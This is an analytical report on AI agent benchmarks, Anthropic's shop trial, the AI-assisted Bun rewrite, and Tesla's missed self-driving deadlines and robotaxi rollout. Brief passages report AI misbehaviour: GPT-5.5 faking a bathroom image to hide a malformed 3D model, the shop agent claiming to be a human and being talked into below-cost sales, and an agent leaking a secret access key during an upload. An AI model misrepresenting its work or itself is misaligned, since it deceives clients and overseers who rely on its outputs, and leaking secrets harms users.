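*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers who had already done them for money. The projects include architecture, product design, video and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. This is a stricter test than a marking scheme because the work is either accepted or rejected.

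In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the 240 projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the improvement may come from a better setup, since the newer agents had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. A company could provide all of these, so it is reasonable to count the improvement they bring.

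Even at the new rate, a firm that took on 100 such projects would satisfy about 16 of its clients. The projects also leave out some of the hardest parts of running a business, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client or takes time to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions.

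In another respect, the index understates how well agents would do Macrohard's work. A software company would need few 3D models or animated advertisements, and agents are better at code than at either of these. The index also excludes back-end development, the programming behind a website or app, because its evaluators could not easily check it. Agents could therefore score low across all freelance work but much higher on the work of a software firm.

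### Office work on a screen

Digital Optimus is supposed to use ordinary programs by looking at the screen, and *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested other companies' agents on this kind of work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old web portal. It must read the instructions, match receipts to bank records and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. Halfway through, a new email changes what the agent should do, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency in the records only by asking the user. The tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and full completion means passing all of a task's checkpoints.

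The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks in June 2026, at a cost of about $72 per task. It earned 54.8 percent of the available points, so it often did much of a task without finishing it. GPT-5.5 completed 13 percent. In a comparison of several models by task length, none completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

The agents failed mostly because they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked, and rarely because they could not click or write code. This weakens Musk's claim that continuous video gives Digital Optimus an advantage. The agents worked from screenshots, which must have hurt them on tasks where the screen kept changing, but only six of the 108 tasks were of that kind.

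Newer models have done better on a related test, Agents' Last Exam. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains that agents do the exam's professional tasks with real software on Windows and Linux, and graders compare the resulting files with hidden reference answers. On the 122 tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate, 45.9 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 percent. The best agents of autumn 2026 therefore still failed more than half of a broad set of professional tasks. These rates cannot be used to measure how much agents have improved since *OSWorld 2.0*, because most of the exam's tasks do not depend mainly on graphical programs.

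### A shop run by an agent

An agent can complete every task it receives and still bankrupt a company by charging too little. Anthropic tested how well an agent runs a business more directly in 2025, when it let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial, which the AI safety company Andon Labs helped set up. The obvious measure of success was whether the shop made money.

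The AI agent running Anthropic's shop lost money at first. In December 2025, Anthropic recalled that employees had talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes for much less than they had cost, and that it had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. By then, the shop had become profitable in a second phase with newer models and better tools. But the agent still ran into legal problems and customers could manipulate it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

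The shop went from a loss to a profit within months, which supports Musk's view that agents are improving quickly. But it was a very easy business to run, because its customers worked in the same building and those who tricked the agent did so for fun. A software company that sells to strangers would attract people who trick businesses for a living, and a bad contract could cost it far more than the shop lost on metal cubes.

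### The Bun port

The strongest evidence for Musk's predictions comes from a real software product, Bun, which is a set of tools for running and packaging programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a team of people could translate by hand.

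Sumner divided the work among four groups of 16 Claude agents, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The agents translated the code in about two days, and every change went through two reviews designed to find faults. At first none of the new code compiled. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors reported by the compiler, the software that turns code into a working program.

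Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. He disclosed this in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), but his ties to the company make an outside check valuable. Sumner wrote that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had used the new Bun since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any public release, which supports the claim.

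A port suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do and the compiler reports many of the mistakes. Nobody had to decide what to build or find the first customer. Sumner also intervened during the work, banning slow commands and reorganising the agents when progress was poor. Under an expert's direction, AI did programming that would otherwise have taken a whole team a long time. This is good evidence that a software company could run with very few programmers, but weaker evidence that it could run with no people.

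### Much more code, slightly more software

Bun is one project with an exceptional engineer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

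| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that extra AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort, so code accumulates awaiting review.

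More new apps appeared overall across four online stores, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The study is limited because the developers chose for themselves whether to adopt AI, although the researchers checked that adopters had not already been pulling ahead. It also leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

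Musk could argue that these results support him, because if human reviewers are the bottleneck, a company without them would avoid it. His spreadsheet comparison uses the same reasoning. But removing the reviewers helps only if agents can review and release software well enough to replace them. It also wouldn't remove the bottleneck in the app stores, because an AI company's customers would still be people with limited time to try new software.

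### Why success at parts does not add up to a company

Small errors add up over a product launch, as they do over the 40 actions needed to pay an invoice. If a launch takes 100 dependent steps and an agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it has about a 37 percent chance of getting them all right.

Real work does not fit this calculation exactly, because some errors do no harm and errors tend to cluster in certain tasks. Longer tasks are also not always harder for agents. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* did worse as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the freelance projects. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they cannot transcribe music that a professional would write down quickly. The calculation depends on the number of steps that can go wrong, and human working time is only a rough guide to that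 number.

Speeding up only the coding also has a limited effect on how fast a firm works overall. Suppose a firm does 100 hours of work, 40 of them coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 4 hours and everything else still takes 60, so the total is 64 hours and the firm is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the firm would be only about 1.7 times as fast. An enormous increase in code can therefore produce only a modest increase in finished software.

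### Whether agents can repair their own mistakes

The best objection to the first calculation is that agents, like people, can check their work. If an agent finds and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, the share of steps left wrong falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of getting all 100 right rises from 37 to about 90 percent. If it fixes half, the chance is about 61 percent. How well agents check their work therefore matters far more than a small improvement in how well they do each step.

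Checking agents' work helps in some settings. The Bun agents fixed about 1,600 errors because a compiler reported where each one was. On the freelance projects, results also improved when one agent criticised another's drafts.

Agents are much worse at judging work when they can't use a program to check it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then accepted 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 8.3 percent, so more than half of the work it passed was not good enough. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it to notice this, which is the kind of computer work that agents still find difficult.

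AI agents also spend little effort recovering from errors and fixing them, which took up less than 7 percent of each agent's activity in *OSWorld 2.0*. That could improve quickly, since developers can train agents to check their work more often or assign separate agents to check it. But a check can miss a mistake when the task appears to have succeeded. One agent uploaded a project as instructed but published a secret access key along with it, and an agent that checked only whether the upload had worked would have found nothing wrong.

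Reliable checking would change the second calculation too, because agents could then take over reviewing and testing as well as coding. If those tasks made up 80 of the firm's 100 hours and became ten times faster, the total would fall to 28 hours, making the firm about 3.6 times as fast. People would still do 20 of those 28 hours of work. In a company run only by AI, agents would have to do that work too.

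## Tesla's self-driving deadlines from 2014 to 2024

Musk has spent more than a decade predicting when AI would drive cars without human supervision. Nearly all the deadlines he gave before 2025 have passed, so these predictions are much easier to judge than most of his AI forecasts.

In September 2013, Musk forecast that Tesla should be able to automate 90 percent of miles driven within three years, according to Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. From 2014 he also predicted cars that would need no driver. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Has Been Promising Self-Driving Cars For 10 Years* covers these promises year by year, and the table lists the main ones.

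| Date | What Musk predicted | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2014 | Technology for a fully autonomous car in five or six years | 2019 to 2020 | Missed |
| October 2014 | Next year's Tesla "probably" 90 percent capable of driving on Autopilot, "for sure highway travel" | End of 2015 | Partly met: Autopilot for highways came out in October 2015 |
| June 2015 | Full self-driving within three years | June 2018 | Missed |
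| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Missed |
| January 2016 | Owners can "summon" a car from across the country | January 2018 | Missed |
| October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2017 | A driver can sleep at the wheel in "about two years" | Spring 2019 | Missed |
| February 2018 | Coast-to-coast drive in "three months, six months at the outside" | August 2018 | Missed |
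| November 2018 | "I think we'll get to full self-driving next year" | End of 2019 | Missed |
| February 2019 | The car collects its owner and drives to the destination "without an intervention" | End of 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | "Over a million robo taxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed: there were none |
| July 2020 | "Basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | End of 2020 | Missed, or partly met on a loose reading |
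| January 2021 | The car drives itself "with reliability in excess of human this year" | End of 2021 | Missed |
| August 2022 | Self-driving "in wide release at least in the U.S." | End of 2022 | Partly met: wide release in November 2022, but with a driver supervising |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving, "maybe what you would call four or five" | End of 2023 | Missed |
| October 2024 | "Fully autonomous, unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year" | End of 2025 | Missed in customers' cars; a robotaxi service with safety monitors began in Austin |

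In 2014, Musk predicted that full autonomy was five or six years away. He shortened this to three years in June 2015 and two years that December. From late 2018, and for the next five years, he usually said it was about a year away.

His wording also became looser at times. In July 2020 he promised only the "basic functionality" for Level 5. That October, Tesla gave a few drivers software that attempted whole journeys, including city streets. The software was Level 2 because it needed a person to correct it. A defender could argue that it still met the promise, though most people who heard "level five" would have expected more.

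### December 2015: full autonomy in two years

Musk made the two-year forecast in an interview with Fortune magazine. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) describes the goal as a car that can drive on any road in any condition. Musk added that it had to be less likely than a person to have an accident. He called this Level 4, the top of the US road safety agency's scale at the time, but it is closer to Level 5 on the SAE scale.

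Tesla had released the first version of Autopilot two months earlier. It could steer and change lanes on highways, but Jalopnik found in a test drive that it did not turn at junctions without the driver's input and could not read traffic lights or signs. The car had one forward-facing camera, a radar, 12 ultrasonic sensors for detecting nearby objects, and a vision chip from the supplier Mobileye.

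Musk was confident because he believed the necessary technology had already been invented. "I think we have all the pieces," he said, and what remained was to refine them and make sure they worked in many environments. He estimated that this would take thousands of people two years. He also thought driving did not need deep intelligence, and compared cars to complicated elevators. Tesla also had a data advantage, because its cars sent back what they recorded and the whole fleet could benefit from it.

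In the same interview, Musk explained well why self-driving was hard. The hacker George Hotz had built a self-driving car in his garage, and Musk dismissed it on the grounds that 2,000 lines of code could not cover the world's "8 billion corner cases", or unusual situations. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he said. Hotz had offered to bet that his system could keep a car in its lane for the full length of one California motorway. Musk declined because success on one road would not show that the system worked everywhere. Ten months later, Musk announced his own demonstration drive.

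By December 2017 no Tesla could drive itself without supervision. Tesla had put new cameras and a new computer in its cars in October 2016, and Musk then said, "You need eight cameras to be self-driving," Inverse reported. The cars on sale when he spoke to Fortune had one camera. He may have been thinking of the next version, which he declined to describe to Korosec, but then Tesla still had to build the system before refining it.

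The month the deadline expired, he told a conference on neural networks that self-driving was about two years away and would be better than human driving in three. His estimate of the time remaining was no shorter than it had been two years earlier.

### October 2016: Los Angeles to New York

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" (reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet*, 2016). That evening Musk told reporters that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York, drop off its passenger and park itself. He said that nobody would touch the controls or the charging cable, and that he felt "pretty good about this goal".

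This is one of Musk's clearest predictions because it has a route, a date and a criterion that anyone could check by watching.

Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across a continent within 14 months, and his confidence came from the new cars' hardware. They had eight cameras instead of one and about 40 times as much computing power, which Musk believed was enough to make them at least twice as safe as a human driver. The software was much less advanced. Tesla had developed the new computer's neural network itself and had not yet tested it enough to switch on several basic features. Buyers temporarily went without automatic emergency braking, collision warning and lane holding, all of which older Teslas had.

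Tesla also published a video in which a Model X appeared to drive itself. Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, whom Musk later put in charge of restarting Macrohard, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that the car was not using technology Tesla had deployed. It appeared to stop at a red light and pull away at a green one, which the system could not do. Elluswamy's team made the video at Musk's request, using a 3D map of a route chosen in advance. Viewers could easily have concluded that Tesla had nearly finished the software.

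In April 2017 Musk again promised a coast-to-coast drive and narrowed the date to November or December. The drive did not take place. "Obviously I missed the mark on that front," he told investors in February 2018, according to the transcript of the *TSLA Q4 2017 Earnings Call*. He said the company had focused on producing the Model 3. He added that it could have made the drive, but only with "too much specialized code" that would have worked only on that route.

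Tesla's cars therefore lacked a general ability to drive. Musk deserves some credit for not using special code for a single route, which could have met the wording of his prediction but would have repeated the method of the 2016 video.

He then gave a new deadline of three months, or six at most, and said customers would get the feature too. In its letter to shareholders that day, Tesla still called the drive "upcoming" and said it had completed an "extensive overhaul" of the software's architecture. The drive had not happened by the end of August 2018. In February 2019 he promised something much broader for that year, a car that could take its owner anywhere without an intervention.

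On the February 2018 call, Musk also explained why he expected self-driving to improve suddenly. He thought it would follow the same exponential path as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo had gone quickly from losing to good players to beating the world champion, and a successor had surpassed it by learning from games against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can lose millions of practice games without hurting anyone. Playing against itself cannot teach a driving program how a real cyclist behaves on an icy road, so somebody has to record such events or build an accurate simulation of them.

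A coast-to-coast drive seems to have happened eventually. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* quotes a reader who says it happened about nine years after the announcement, with people doing the charging. If so, Tesla met the goal late and only in part, since its software for customers still required a driver to watch the road.

### April 2019: a million robotaxis

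Musk made his boldest self-driving prediction on 22 April 2019, at an event for investors called Autonomy Day. "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robo taxis for Tesla by next year," he said. He set out three steps, which Dennin quotes in full:

1. By the end of 2019 the software would be "feature complete", so that it could attempt every part of a journey.
2. By the middle of 2020 Tesla would be confident that nobody in the car needed to touch the wheel or look out of the window.
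3. By the end of 2020 regulators in at least some places would start to approve this.

At a Tesla event in 2019, Musk said he expected over a million robotaxis "next year for sure". Owners would add the cars they already had to an app-based network, so Tesla would not have to build a million taxis. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) reported that Tesla would take 20 to 30 percent of the fares and estimated that each car could earn a gross profit of $30,000 a year. A reporter at the event quoted Musk as saying of some of the earnings figures, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there." The remark does not show that he chose the date in the same way.

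His stated reasons were again mostly about hardware. Tesla had designed its own chip, and its new computer could perform 144 trillion operations a second, twelve times the figure Musk had given in 2016. The company had also overhauled the neural network that interpreted the camera images. Musk called lidar, which measures distance with lasers, a "fool's errand", although competitors such as Waymo relied on it. The software in customers' cars was still at Level 2, and Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, as the Deccan Chronicle noted that week.

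Musk may have meant cars capable of working as robotaxis, rather than cars already doing so. In another statement from the event, which Jalopnik quotes, he spoke of over a million cars with self-driving hardware and software so reliable that no one needed to pay attention. The prediction failed either way, because no Tesla had software that reliable.

On 9 March 2021, officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, about Musk's claims that Teslas would drive themselves that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) quotes a memo by the head of the department's autonomous vehicles branch, which says, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." This is the official's paraphrase, so Moore may have put it more gently.

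Moore also told the department that to move above Level 2, a car would have to drive about one or two million miles for each time the driver had to step in. Tesla was then testing its most advanced software in 824 cars, 753 of them driven by employees. Together the cars had covered just over 153,000 miles. Even if drivers had stepped in only once, that would have been less than a sixth of the lower figure.

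Tesla told California DMV officials that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", according to Engadget's *Tesla told the California DMV Elon Musk exaggerated Full Self-Driving timeline*. This suggests that he arrives at his dates by extending the recent rate of progress. His engineers instead compared the current software with the standard it had to meet, and would not say when it would meet that standard.

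### Why a good demonstration says little

Much of driving is repetitive, so software that handles common situations can look nearly finished. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual event, such as a sofa lying in the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. If each kind occurs once in 10 million miles, a car will encounter one of them about every 10,000 miles, or roughly once a year. A 20-mile demonstration will almost certainly include none. If engineers teach the software to handle 900 of them, the car will still encounter one of the other 100 about every 100,000 miles.

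Some unusual events on the road are much more common than others. Engineers encounter the common ones first and change the software to handle them, so it improves quickly at the start. After that, each fix helps less, and finding the next problem takes more miles of driving. Anyone who extends the early rate of improvement will predict a date that is too soon.

A coast-to-coast drive would also have been weaker evidence than it sounds. If serious mistakes occurred at random, once every 5,000 miles on average, the software would have a 57 percent chance of completing the roughly 2,800-mile trip without one. In three tries, it would have a 92 percent chance of completing at least one such trip. Moore's standard for driving without a supervisor was at least 200 times stricter than one mistake in 5,000 miles.

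Musk understood this difference. In 2017 he told the TED conference that a car that crashed once in a thousand trips would not be good enough to sleep in. Someone who made two trips a day in such a car would have a crash about every 16 months. In the same conversation, he still predicted that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

### How many miles show that a car is safer than a person

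In the United States, people die in road crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven. Take one as a round figure, and suppose that a self-driving system is exactly as dangerous as a human driver. The chance that it will drive *n* miles without a death is then:

*e*^(−*n* / 100 million)

A long run without a death is good evidence that a system is safer than a human driver if a system only as safe as a human would be unlikely to achieve it. A common standard for "unlikely" is a chance of 5 percent or less. Solving for *n* at 5 percent gives 100 million times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 300 million miles. The 824 cars in Tesla's 2021 test, at 10,000 miles a year each, would have needed 36 years to drive that far.

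That requirement applies only if nobody dies during the test. A single death raises it to about 474 million miles. A system only 20 percent safer than human drivers would be involved in many deaths over a long test, and showing that its death rate was lower than theirs would take about 7 billion miles.

Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. If human drivers have one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles, about 1.5 million miles without one would be good evidence that a system crashes no more often than they do. The 2021 test had covered about a tenth of that distance. Its drivers were also responsible for preventing crashes, so even a perfect record would have shown that the car and driver were safe together, but would have revealed very little about the car alone.

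In July 2016 Tesla estimated that worldwide approval of self-driving would take around 6 billion miles of driving, and that its cars were collecting just over 3 million a day. At that rate, reaching the total would have taken about five and a half years, until the beginning of 2022. A growing fleet would have shortened this, but people were driving those miles, and the full self-driving software that Tesla wanted to prove safe did not exist yet.

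### Repeated redesigns

Tesla also kept changing its self-driving system while trying to finish it. In 2016 it replaced the cameras and computer, and advertised a radar that could detect objects through heavy rain, fog, dust and "even the car ahead". It overhauled the software's architecture by early 2018, and introduced its own chip and a rebuilt vision network in 2019. In 2021 Musk decided to rely on cameras alone instead of using radar as well, and said cameras and neural networks were the only way to a general solution to self-driving.

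Each change may have been an improvement, and a company should replace a design it finds inadequate. But a redesign makes some of the earlier testing less useful, because results from the old system may not apply to the new one. The clearest example is the cars of October 2016, which had better hardware than their predecessors but for a while could do less. Frequent changes also make it hard to collect hundreds of millions of miles on any one version.

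The redesigns count against Musk's reasoning as well as his dates. In 2015 he said that Tesla had all the pieces, and in 2016 he said that its cars had all the necessary hardware. Each time, the company later decided it needed something different. If he did not yet know what the finished system would require, he had little basis for estimating when it would be done.

### What Tesla delivered

Tesla made progress in these years and met some of its shorter deadlines. In October 2020 it released a beta, or test version, of Full Self-Driving on the date Musk had announced. The software could attempt to drive on city streets, far beyond what Autopilot did in 2015. Claims Journal (2021) reported that only a small number of employees and customers received it.

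In August 2022 Musk said he hoped to have self-driving in wide release in the United States by the end of the year. In November Tesla opened the beta to every North American owner who had paid for the package, dropping its requirement that they also have a high safety score. The release was on time, but a driver still had to supervise.

Musk was fairly reliable in predicting when Tesla would release software that was nearly ready, much as he has been with Grok models that were days from release. He was wrong about when the software would become good enough to work without a person. Tesla largely controls when it releases software, since it can ship an imperfect product with a warning to the driver, but it cannot choose when that software becomes safer than a person.

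### Did regulators cause the delay?

Musk often said that regulatory approval could take longer than the technology. In 2015 he expected regulators to need another year, and five years or more in some places. In June 2016 he called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem" and again allowed at least a year for regulators. In April 2020 he said the robotaxi software still looked on track for that year and called approval "the big unknown". A defender can therefore argue that Musk was predicting when Tesla's technology would be ready, and that officials decided when people could use it.

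This is partly true. Rules differed between states and countries, and a million robotaxis would probably have needed permission from many of them to start work in 2020. California's draft rules of December 2015 would have banned fully driverless cars from public roads. But Musk agreed with that ban for the time being, telling Korosec, "The data is not yet there to support a fully autonomous vehicle."

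The argument fails for the three predictions above because Tesla missed the technical part of each one. Under the schedule Musk gave at Autonomy Day, Tesla would be satisfied by the middle of 2020 that no one needed to watch the road, and regulators would have to agree only after that. He blamed the missed coast-to-coast drive on Model 3 production and the need for special code, and did not mention regulators. He did not specify which regulations he had in mind when he predicted robotaxis, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Tesla Plans To Launch a Robotaxi Network In 2020*.

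Waymo began running a very limited robotaxi service in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2018, so at least one state was willing to allow such services. Waymo worked in a small area and used lidar, while Tesla wanted software that could drive anywhere using cameras. Waymo's progress shows that a company with a narrower system could operate a robotaxi service, but not that Tesla's goal was achievable by 2020.

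Before the March 2021 call, Tesla had told California's DMV that the beta would never be full self-driving, according to Jalopnik's *'Elon's Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality'*. Tesla had a reason to understate the software's abilities, because California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles do not apply to Level 2 systems. But Moore's figure of one or two million miles per intervention is an engineering standard. The software was still far short of it nine months after Musk had expected drivers to be able to stop watching the road, so Tesla had no driverless system for regulators to delay.

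## Tesla's robotaxi service since 2025, a late and partial fulfilment

On 22 June 2025 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in cars with an empty driver's seat. A safety monitor in the front passenger seat of each car supervised the driving and could stop the car. The service began with about ten cars, in a limited area and for invited riders only. Musk had once predicted a million robotaxis by the end of 2020. The service has grown quickly since its launch, but it has fulfilled his prediction only late and in part.

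### From monitors to empty cars

Tesla withdrew the monitors in stages. Webtekno's *Tesla'dan Otonom Sürüşte Yeni Eşik* reports that Tesla first moved them from the front seat into cars that followed the robotaxis, and later relied on remote staff who could help when necessary. Tesla counts driverless miles from 22 January 2026. Six days later, it told investors that unsupervised rides were available in Austin and that more than 500 vehicles were giving paid rides, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Most of those vehicles probably still had a person in the front. In July, a Wells Fargo analyst was still asking why the number of vehicles was "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds", according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

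Unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston in April and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. Tesla also operates in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with a person in the driver's seat. Its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, attributed this to regulations, Electrek reported in October 2025. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) gives a different reason, that Tesla does not want to share its data with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Both explanations can be true if the permit requires Tesla to share the data.

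On 3 September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, to its Austin service. The Cybercab fleet there grew from fewer than 40 to more than 300 in about a month, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound* (2026). The Cybercab reached Dallas in November and is due in Miami on 10 December. By 2 December Tesla had nearly 1,400 robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, including 627 Cybercabs, according to figures from the website RobotaxiTracker cited in Infobae's *Tesla lanzará viajes públicos en Miami con Cybercab* (2026). ITHome (IT之家) reported in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) that the Austin service area had just grown by 56 percent to 689 square miles.

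The Cybercab's legal position is uncertain. US safety standards normally require a brake pedal, though a manufacturer can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 cars a year. Tesla did not apply, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026). It certified the car itself, and the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry within hours of the first paid rides. Su's (苏) *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (2026) reported that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about the certification, with answers due by 30 October. If NHTSA rejects Tesla's reasoning, the 2,500 limit could matter a great deal, because Tesla's factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. Tesla could still use its Model Y robotaxis, which have the usual controls.

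### How far the cars have driven

In its update for the third quarter of 2026, Tesla reported nearly 2 million cumulative unsupervised miles at the end of September, eight times the total three months earlier, according to Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026). That implies about 250,000 miles at the end of June, which is consistent with the 380,000 that Tesla announced on 22 July (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026).

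| Date in 2026 | Cumulative unsupervised miles, according to Tesla |
|---|---|
| 30 June | About 250,000 (calculated from the September total) |
| 22 July | 380,000 |
| 3 September | 1 million |
| 30 September | Nearly 2 million |
| 18 October | 3.1 million |
| 2 December | 10 million "autonomous" miles, which may include supervised ones |

From early September to mid-October, the total grew by a little under 20 percent a week. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, had told investors in July that growth was "literally exponential" but still at an early stage. The next three months confirmed his claim, though sceptics had reason to doubt it when the fleet was so small.

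The December figure is less clear because, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla did not explain which miles it had counted. If the unsupervised total had kept growing by 18 percent a week after 18 October, it would have reached about 9 million by 2 December, so the claim is plausible even without supervised miles. But Tesla could also have included supervised miles. By July, paying customers had already travelled about 2.1 million miles with a monitor or driver on board.

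Austin supplied 68 percent of the driverless miles up to 18 October, and the three Florida cities together only 5 percent, according to Tesla's safety data in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Less than 4 percent of the miles were in rain. In October the cars mostly drove on slower roads rather than motorways, often in a small part of each metropolitan area, and ran only from 6 a.m. to midnight. Elluswamy had written on 4 September that all-night service would come in the "next month or so", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Seven weeks later, all-night service was still a goal for the rest of the year.

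### The comparison with Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by August, more than 100 times Tesla's total of nearly 2 million at the end of September. Paul Miller, an analyst at Forrester, gave Waymo an even higher figure of more than 220 million by the end of March, perhaps because he counted different kinds of driving. In July Waymo was adding about 4 million miles a week, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026). At that rate, it needed less than four days to cover the distance that Tesla's empty cars had driven in eight months.

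Total miles favour the company that started first, so weekly miles better measure each company's current size. If all 10 million of Tesla's miles were unsupervised, the company averaged about 1 million a week from mid-October to early December, roughly a quarter of Waymo's July pace. That would be a large gain in a few months, though Waymo has probably grown since July too.

Musk had expected Tesla to expand differently from Waymo, which prepares one city at a time. Before the Austin launch he called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere", but a year later Tesla was also adding one city at a time. Lars Moravy, who runs its vehicle engineering, told investors that this was because the rules differed between cities, and Taneja added that Tesla wanted to solve software and operating problems in a small fleet first. These reasons are sensible, but they also support Waymo's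 approach.

Tesla's remaining advantage is cost. Unlike Waymo's cars, the Cybercab has no lidar, and it sells for about $30,000. Moravy said in Teslarati's *Tesla has a Cybercab problem nobody saw coming* (2026) that Tesla can already build the car faster than it can put it into service. A shortage of cars therefore does not explain why the service is still small.

### What the crash data can show

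Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in its first 3.1 million driverless miles. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 crashes with injuries over the same distance. If the robotaxis had injury crashes at that rate, the chance of having none would be *e*^(−9.1), or about 1 in 9,000. Even if Tesla's estimate for human drivers is three times too high, the chance would be only about 5 percent.

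This is good evidence about injuries, provided Tesla has counted correctly, but much weaker evidence about rarer events. Tesla expected human drivers to have only about 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles, so an ordinary driver would also have a better than even chance of hitting none. For deaths, 3.1 million miles is about 1 percent of the 300 million needed to draw a conclusion.

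Companies must also report crashes of automated cars to the federal government, which gives outsiders a partial check. Tesla had reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Particle News. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because the federal reports include minor bumps that a driver would not report to the police, and they count crashes regardless of who caused them.

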